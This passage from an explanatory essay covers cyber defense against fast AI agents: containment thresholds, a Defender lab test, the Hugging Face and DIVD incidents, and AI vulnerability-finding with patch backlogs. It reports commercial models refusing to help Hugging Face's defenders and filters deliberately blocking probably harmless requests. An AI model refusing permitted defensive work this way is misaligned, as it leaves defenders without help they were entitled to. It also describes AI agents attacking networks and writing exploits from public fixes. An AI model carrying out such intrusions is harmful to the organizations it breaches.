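Faster triage saves 19 minutes, but the response is still too slow to stop the average intruder. Even if software triages and decides almost instantly, the response is too slow if people then need half an hour to isolate the machine and lock the accounts. But breakout times vary, and in this example faster triage nearly doubles the chance of acting in time. Comparing averages, as MalwareTech does, understates that benefit. Automatic containment helps far more, although even three minutes is too slow to stop an intruder who moves on in 27 seconds.

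In the simulated exercise that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, an AI assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. By the same calculation, if the average breakout time is 29 minutes, that would raise the chance of acting in time only from practically zero to between 4 and 5%.

A late response can still prevent some of the damage. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which investigates breaches, found that the fastest attackers it dealt with needed 72 minutes to steal data after breaking in. A team that needs 42 minutes to respond would be too late to stop an average breakout but would still stop that theft. However, a team can't respond until it detects the intrusion, and almost half of ransomware victims lose data before then, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*.

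The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit, published an unusually detailed timeline of its response after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. Columbus reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and nine more hours to contain it. Instant detection would have shortened the total of more than 28 hours by about 1%.

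DIVD isn't a typical company, since its volunteers had to assemble in person. Columbus dates the attack to September 21, but *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on September 24. If both dates are right, the 19 minutes can't be counted from the first break-in.

Some of the delay takes almost no effort to remove. Tim Burke, who runs a technology consulting firm, told Muncaster that organizations should know in advance who has the authority to order containment. In the table's example, settling this in advance would save ten minutes without any AI.

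### Automatic containment and its price

Most security software for individual computers can disconnect a computer as soon as the software raises a certain kind of alert. MalwareTech recommends cutting the computer off from the internet as well as from the internal network. He argues that a company can always reconnect a computer later but can't undo a ransomware attack on its network.

The price is that false alarms also disconnect machines. Here, let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of isolating a machine because of a false alarm, and *B* the loss that isolation avoids if the attack is real. Isolating the machine wastes (1 − *p*)*C* on average and avoids an average loss of *pB*. It is therefore worthwhile when

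*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

If a false alarm costs $500, perhaps because an employee loses half a day's work, and isolation avoids a $500,000 loss, isolating the machine is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.1%. The company should therefore isolate the machine even if only one in 900 such alerts is real.

That doesn't justify isolating a machine after every alert. At the Illinois supercomputing center, only about 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks, a tenth of the threshold. A company with 100,000 such alerts a day would spend $50 million on false alarms to avoid $5 million in losses. Automatic isolation makes sense only for kinds of alerts that indicate real attacks much more often than average.

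MalwareTech's main example is an alert for theft of stored credentials, which he says is rarely false. But when Prinos and Brush examined one Microsoft rule that blocks this kind of theft, it fired 55 times in their laboratory, always or nearly always on ordinary system software. Microsoft's log records each process at most once an hour, so the rule may have caught attacks that the log left out, and MalwareTech may have had other alerts in mind. Still, a company should check how often a rule is wrong before letting it disconnect people.

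*B* also depends on how often analysts would have stopped the attack in time anyway, so faster attackers justify isolating machines on weaker evidence. Suppose a full breach costs $500,000 and analysts stop nine attacks in ten before they do any damage. Automatic isolation then saves an average of only $50,000 per real attack, and the threshold rises to about 1%. If faster intruders mean analysts stop only one attack in ten, *B* rises to $450,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

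An intruder could abuse automatic isolation much as attackers abuse lockouts, by setting off alerts on purpose. Taking 2,000 computers offline this way would cost $1 million at $500 each, and probably more, because a company can work around one missing laptop more easily than 2,000. Requiring a person's approval after the first 50 isolations would limit the disruption, but it would also limit how much of a large attack the software could stop on its own.

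Hospitals and factories have to set the threshold separately for each machine. If isolating a computer stops a production line at a cost of $50,000, and *B* is still $500,000, the threshold is about 9%, roughly 90 times the threshold for the office computer. Cutting off a system that controls machinery or displays a patient's medication could also injure someone, and a dollar figure captures that harm poorly.

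But a hospital can't set every threshold high, because ransomware that spreads through its network could disrupt treatment everywhere at once. The hospital might isolate reception computers automatically and require a phone call before disconnecting anything in an operating theater. It could also lower *C* with a narrower response, such as locking one account or blocking outside connections while leaving the machine running.

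### An automatic response in a laboratory

Prinos and Brush's laboratory attacks, in which leftover alerts led Microsoft Defender to cut off later runs, also show how a commercial product contains an intruder. They left Defender's automatic response fully on, which is the default, and attacked seven Windows computers and one Linux machine with NodeZero, an automated penetration testing tool that attacks a network to find its weaknesses. In the early runs, Defender isolated machines, locked accounts, and stopped the tool's attempts to steal credentials and move around the network.

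Leftover alerts seem to explain most of the difference in how many actions the automatic response blocked. It blocked 111 and 991 actions in two baseline attacks before the researchers began fully clearing old alerts, and 2 and 71 in two baseline attacks afterward. Across all four, Defender detected at least 95% of the recorded attack events but prevented at most about 3%. A company facing its first attack would therefore get many alerts but little containment.

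The response was also hard to predict. The attacks with 111 and 991 blocks were two days apart, on the same machines and with the same settings. Defender restricted essentially one user account, the one NodeZero had started from, and did not restrict the administrator account or others the tool used. Parallel agents with several stolen accounts might be able to continue after a response like that.

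To undo the response, the researchers could reconnect isolated machines through software, but they had to unlock accounts by hand. In a company, the work of undoing a response would be part of *C*.

A laboratory with eight machines is enough to show that existing software can contain an automated attack without human intervention, and that old alerts can trigger the containment. But the laboratory had no employees who could be locked out, so the test couldn't measure how much the response would disrupt their work. It also involved only one security product and one attack tool, which is a poor model of hundreds of agents that share discoveries. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, but they had no obvious commercial reason to report that Defender had stopped it.

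The experiment also tested two language models as defenders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco. They could change Defender's settings only between attacks, each of which took one to two hours. In six of eight trials, they ended up with the same three settings, two that protect credentials in memory and one that restricts remote commands. The settings the models switched on accounted for only 1.8% of blocks in Claude's trials and 0.7% in the Cisco model's. Defender's automatic response accounted for nearly all the rest.

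Nobody seems to have published a test of hundreds of agents against a live security team or an AI system that responds in real time. AISI's network tests had nobody defending the networks, so combining their results with response times like these can't show who would win.

### How Hugging Face responded

The attack on Hugging Face was slow enough that people could have stopped it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and lost access on July 13. They gained administrator rights over several clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

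With a prompt alert, even a team that needed six hours to contain the intrusion would probably have kept the agents from gaining those administrator rights. Paging an engineer within minutes of a severe alert on any day of the week, as Hugging Face now does, could therefore make a large difference, though the engineer would still find a 29-minute deadline hard to meet.

The cleanup was thorough once it began. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, and started replacing others as a precaution. Many companies fail to revoke stolen credentials, but according to Willison, Hugging Face had already revoked its own when OpenAI called on July 20 to ask it to.

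Hugging Face had to find out what the attacking agents had touched to know which credentials to replace. Its own AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. A person who spent one minute on each event would need about 280 hours, so the company's claim that this took hours instead of days is plausible. Such analysis speeds up the investigation but doesn't help much if nobody has cut the intruder off.

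The commercial models' refusal to help with this work may have been partly a deliberate choice by their developers. According to The Stack, Anthropic had acknowledged on June 30 that it set its safety filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so they may not have been Anthropic's.

An AI company deciding whether to help a user faces much the same trade-off as a security team deciding whether to isolate a machine. It weighs the harm of turning away a defender against the harm of helping an attacker, and most of the harm in either case falls on others. A defender in the middle of an intrusion can't do much about the company's decision.

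Hugging Face also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company by switching to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Smaller organizations may lack the hardware or staff for this, so they might do better to arrange access to a less restricted commercial model before an incident.

### Controls that need no response

Preventive controls work even if nobody notices the attack. MalwareTech's first example is protecting credentials. When a support technician logs in to an employee's computer remotely, Windows can keep a hash of the technician's password in memory, and an intruder who steals the hash can often use it in place of the password. A feature called Credential Guard keeps such secrets in a separate virtual environment that an intruder on the machine can't reach, so working faster doesn't help an agent steal them.

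Companies often set up all their computers with the same local administrator password. If 500 machines share one and accept remote logins, an intruder who steals it can get into all 500. Microsoft's LAPS, a tool that manages these passwords, gives each machine a different one, so a stolen password works on only one machine.

Network segmentation limits which machines can connect to one another. In an undivided network of 500 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to reach the other 499. In a network split into 25 isolated groups of 20, the intruder can try to reach only 19.

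The attack on DIVD shows the value and limits of segmentation. The agents used two previously unknown flaws to gain full control of DIVD's helpdesk system within seconds, faster than any team could have reacted. DIVD told Muncaster that segmentation and its response team kept the attackers from getting deeper into the network. The attackers still reached some other services and took volunteers' data.

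Least privilege means giving each account only the rights it needs. Hugging Face did not follow this rule with its shared service account, which had administrator rights over several clusters. MalwareTech adds that people should never log in to employees' computers with an account that has administrator rights over the whole network, because an intruder may be waiting there to steal the credentials.

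None of these controls has to act faster than the intruder, so speed doesn't weaken them, but large numbers of attempts can still expose gaps. Suppose one of 500 machines holds a readable administrator credential. An intruder who checks ten machines at random has a 2% chance of finding it, while a group of agents that checks all 500 is certain to. A company that protects 99% of its machines may therefore be fairly safe from a hurried human crew but not from agents that check every machine, unless segmentation keeps most of the machines out of reach.

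Many organizations have such gaps, partly because hardening a network takes time and can break things. Prinos and Brush note that Defender alone has more than 100 recommended settings. Microsoft advises companies to run each policy for 30 days without enforcing it, so they can find and exempt the legitimate programs it would block. The researchers estimate that engineers need weeks to enforce a policy and days to reverse it. Older equipment can also prevent hardening. The researchers couldn't use Credential Guard in their own laboratory because the virtual machines didn't meet its hardware requirements.

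Financial incentives can also discourage companies from hardening their systems. MalwareTech says some companies buy a monitoring service mainly to satisfy a cyber insurance form, and many install security products without changing the default rules. Insurance rarely covers the full cost of a serious attack, but companies have to pay for hardening now to protect against an attack that may never happen.

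He suggests finding the gaps by assuming that an intruder will get in. The company gives testers an employee's login or control of one workstation, then checks whether preventive controls or automatic rules stop them without the security team having to step in. Agents could make such tests cheap enough to repeat after every major change to the network. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens when it had several models search its own cloud platform for weaknesses.

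## Who gains from automated bug-finding

Agents can look for flaws in the software a network runs on as well as gaps in the network itself. A software flaw that an attacker could use is a vulnerability, and code that uses it is an exploit. Attackers and defenders can use the same agents to find the same vulnerabilities, so better agents help both. Who benefits more depends largely on how quickly each side can act on what it finds. An attacker may be able to use a vulnerability within hours, while defenders have to write a fix, release it and get everyone to install it.

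### Why the search suits parallel agents

Searching a program for bugs on private machines doesn't trigger lockouts or alerts, and the work is easy to divide. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers divided it. Each agent worked in a sealed-off environment without internet access and started from a different file of the same program, so that hundreds of agents wouldn't all report the same bug. The researchers first had the model rank the files, then began with those it rated most likely to contain a serious bug.

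The results are fairly easy to check for at least one important kind of bug. Many serious vulnerabilities involve a program reading or writing memory it shouldn't, and existing tools detect this reliably, which removes much of the human checking that slowed the GTG-1002 spies. The researchers sent Mozilla 112 such reports about its Firefox browser, all from the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real. Flaws that don't make a program misbehave visibly, such as letting one customer see another's bill, are harder to confirm.

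### What the searches found

In August 2025, seven teams competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Their automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to Adkins and colleagues. The organizers had planted these vulnerabilities for the contest, although Adkins and colleagues call them new. The contest was a good test of whether such systems work, but it didn't measure how many unknown flaws they would find in ordinary software.

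Eight months later, Anthropic reported results on real software. Its researchers ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that could let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Someone who wanted only that bug should therefore expect to pay about $20,000. For someone who can use all the findings, the same total works out to a few hundred dollars each.

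Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost about $10,000 and revealed a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit, though.

The improvement in writing exploits was larger. Given flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised web page, so these exploits were not complete attacks on Firefox users.

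Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

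### How much better the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

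No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the count may have risen because defenders searched harder, rather than because the model was much better at finding flaws.

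A startup called AISLE also claims that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw is presumably easier than finding it among thousands of files, so this doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws themselves. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Epoch AI's more cautious view seems better supported, since Mozilla's count rose more than tenfold, though Mozilla may also have spent more on the second search.

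Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantages in bug-finding are that it produces fewer false reports and is better at identifying which flaws matter. Both help because people still have to check the reports.

### First the attacker, then the defender

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, at given levels of investment. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance can shift as both sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other.

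In their model, a system has *N* vulnerabilities. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defenders together find *D*. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defenders missed, which are known as zero-days. The defenders miss a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to have

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days, where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds ten, the defenders will probably have missed nine of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker with nine zero-days. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all 100. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border,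 which becomes far more valuable once it has no gaps.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than it predicts. The model also assumes that developers add no new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders reach the second half of the curve only if they find most flaws faster than developers add them.

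### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied an older kind of automated search, in which a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Their tests on nearly 300 open-source programs implied that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed.

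To see why, suppose one bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. The second bug takes about twice as long to find as the first, and the eleventh takes about a thousand times as long. Böhme and Falk infer that real bugs roughly follow this pattern, with a few easy to find and many rare. The rule wouldn't hold if all bugs were equally easy to find.

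This pattern favors whoever searches first and fixes the bugs they find. In one of their examples, Google no longer finds new bugs with 25,000 machines. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

But if Google left those five bugs unfixed, an attacker with a tenth as many machines as Google's 2.5 million could find them all in about ten months. Known bugs are easy to find again, so a long list of unfixed ones is dangerous even if the defender keeps it secret.

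### Whether agents follow these patterns

Agents read code and test ideas about it instead of searching at random as fuzzers do. Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's paper pointed out that a better tool can make a given bug far easier to find. Mythos Preview's discovery of a bug in FFmpeg is an example. A defender who has found every bug one model can find may therefore have more to find when the next model appears.

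The curl library, which many programs use to transfer data, shows how hard it can be to find new flaws late in such a search. Experts had audited it heavily, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then produced five reports, only one of which described a real vulnerability, and that one was minor. Firefox looks more like a program early in a new search, when flaws are easier to find. But nobody seems to have published how the number of new flaws grows as more agents search the same program, so it isn't clear whether agents need exponentially more computing power to keep finding new flaws, as fuzzers do.

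Software as a whole evidently still has many flaws left to find. Anthropic's count of possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects rose from 23,019 in May to 37,966 in November. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, concludes that attackers already have more vulnerabilities available than they can exploit. If so, the larger danger is that agents let attackers exploit more of the vulnerabilities they already have, since finding new ones adds little danger by itself.

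Some signs suggest that different searchers find the same flaws, which would help the defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only two duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, but 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 1,654 duplicates by November. Some of that increase may be due to Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about vulnerabilities.

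### The queue for repairs

Most of the flaws in open-source projects that Anthropic (2026) tracks on its dashboard are still unfixed. The table's November figures come from that dashboard. The May 22 count comes from a copy of the dashboard's figures that Coopersmith (2026) made the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The last two rows are new calculations.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
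|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

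This probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, and some of those are wrong. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanners. Claude also rates many real flaws as more urgent than they are. Where Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may know, for instance, that no outsider can reach the faulty code.

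VulnCheck reports even fewer fixes, 217. It counts entries marked as fixed in the ledger, which covers less than a fifth of the findings. The dashboard gives a total of 629. Garrity found a similar mismatch in September and suspects that nobody reviews the ledger carefully. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, disputes part of VulnCheck's reading and points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and fix flaws in their own products, which never appear in the ledger.

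Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic says businesses using its scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the difference to the businesses owning their code, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

### The people who receive the reports

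In 2025, AI tools flooded maintainers with reports of bugs that didn't exist. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in April 2026 that reports from AI tools were still arriving, but that more reports described confirmed vulnerabilities than before AI. This is good for curl's users, but it makes more work for maintainers, because fixing a real vulnerability takes longer than closing a nonsense report.

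Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches. The curl project took a summer break from security reports. The volunteers who assign vulnerability numbers for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, then paused from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says they had no emergencies during the break. The volunteers published 34 vulnerabilities that September, more than in any earlier month, although they worked for only about half of it.

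AI can take over part of this work by removing duplicate reports, writing steps to reproduce a bug and drafting a patch. Somebody still has to decide whether the patch breaks anything, and a volunteer may reasonably want to understand code before shipping it to millions of people. Anthropic's plans for expanding the project include gradually shifting its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. That seems sensible, because finding flaws faster adds little when reports already arrive seven times as fast as patches.

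### What slow repair does to the theory

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it. Suppose instead that defenders fix only a share *r* of what they find. The attacker can then expect to have

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *rD*)/*N*

usable flaws. The table applies this to the program with 100 flaws, again with both sides searching equally hard. The 12% column uses the patched share from Anthropic's dashboard. The formula and the figures are an extension of the model, not results from the paper.

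| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

More searching by both sides eventually favors the defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix half or less, the attacker's total keeps rising until the defenders have found every flaw.

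The dashboard's 12% should rise as maintainers work through the queue. The figure doesn't measure how many of these flaws attackers have found. VulnCheck knows of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited only two of them. That is reassuring for now, though attackers may have found some of the unpublished flaws.

### From patch to attack

Users remain at risk until they install a patch, and attackers can study it in the meantime. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. This assumes that attackers can't easily work out the flaw themselves.

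In open-source projects, the code that fixes a flaw is often public before users get the new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which makes secrecy less useful. Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview support this. Given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it, the model wrote working exploits without human help. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000, whereas such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

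Suppose a company installs a patch 14 days after its release. If attackers need ten days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 13, and it would have to install the patch within five days to limit its exposure to four again. Official deadlines haven't always been set with such fast attackers in mind. In 2021, CISA generally gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The agents in the 2026 PaperCut campaign first broke into a victim's system in under four hours.

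According to Anthropic, a large share of the harm from hacking comes from flaws that are public but only some users have patched. Each new patch gives attackers another flaw to try on everyone who hasn't installed it. So when defenders find and fix flaws faster, they also create more work for every IT department that uses the software, and more risk for those that are slow to patch.

### Patching in a hurry

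Faster patching is risky too, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Suppose a company installs 50 patches a month, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, the chance of at least one outage in a month is 22%. With five times as many patches, it is 71%. A fivefold increase is realistic, since Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Skipping tests to save time would raise the risk further.

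In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike said the incident was not a cyberattack. The company had sent the update to customers without first trying it on a small group.

That update shows how much damage a bad one can do when it reaches millions of machines at once, although it was not a patch for a vulnerability. Companies can reduce the damage by installing a patch on a few machines first and on the rest a day later, but that gives attackers another day to exploit the unpatched machines.

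### What decides who gains

Early access helps defenders only if they can finish the repairs before attackers catch up. The lag AISI measured for open-weight models suggests that Glasswing's partners had a head start of four to seven months. A serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, so a maintainer who handles one at a time could fix 8 to 15 in that period.

The 1,596 reports from before May 22 went to 281 projects, an average of fewer than six each, which a typical project should have been able to handle in the usual 90 days. By November 2, all those reports were well past 90 days old, yet the total number of patches was still only 39% of the number of reports. Some of the reports were certainly wrong, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 without vetting them. But a few months' warning is evidently not much help to volunteers who have other jobs.

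Defenders are in the strongest position when they can search code before release, because attackers don't have a copy yet and users don't have to install a patch. Carlini and colleagues expect this to give defenders the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition. Browser makers are probably closest to this position today. They own their code, can pay for the search, and update most users' browsers automatically, so flaws missed before release don't stay exposed for long once they are found.

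The prospects are much worse for products that nobody maintains, such as old medical equipment or a router whose manufacturer has closed. Many of these products contain shared open-source code. For example, billions of devices use the encryption library wolfSSL, in which Mythos Preview found a serious flaw. The library's developers have fixed it, but a device stays vulnerable until its maker sends out an update, and some makers never will. For such devices, bug-finding can help attackers even when only defenders do it, because the public fix shows where the flaw is. Owners have to replace these devices or rely on other defenses, such as keeping them off the internet.
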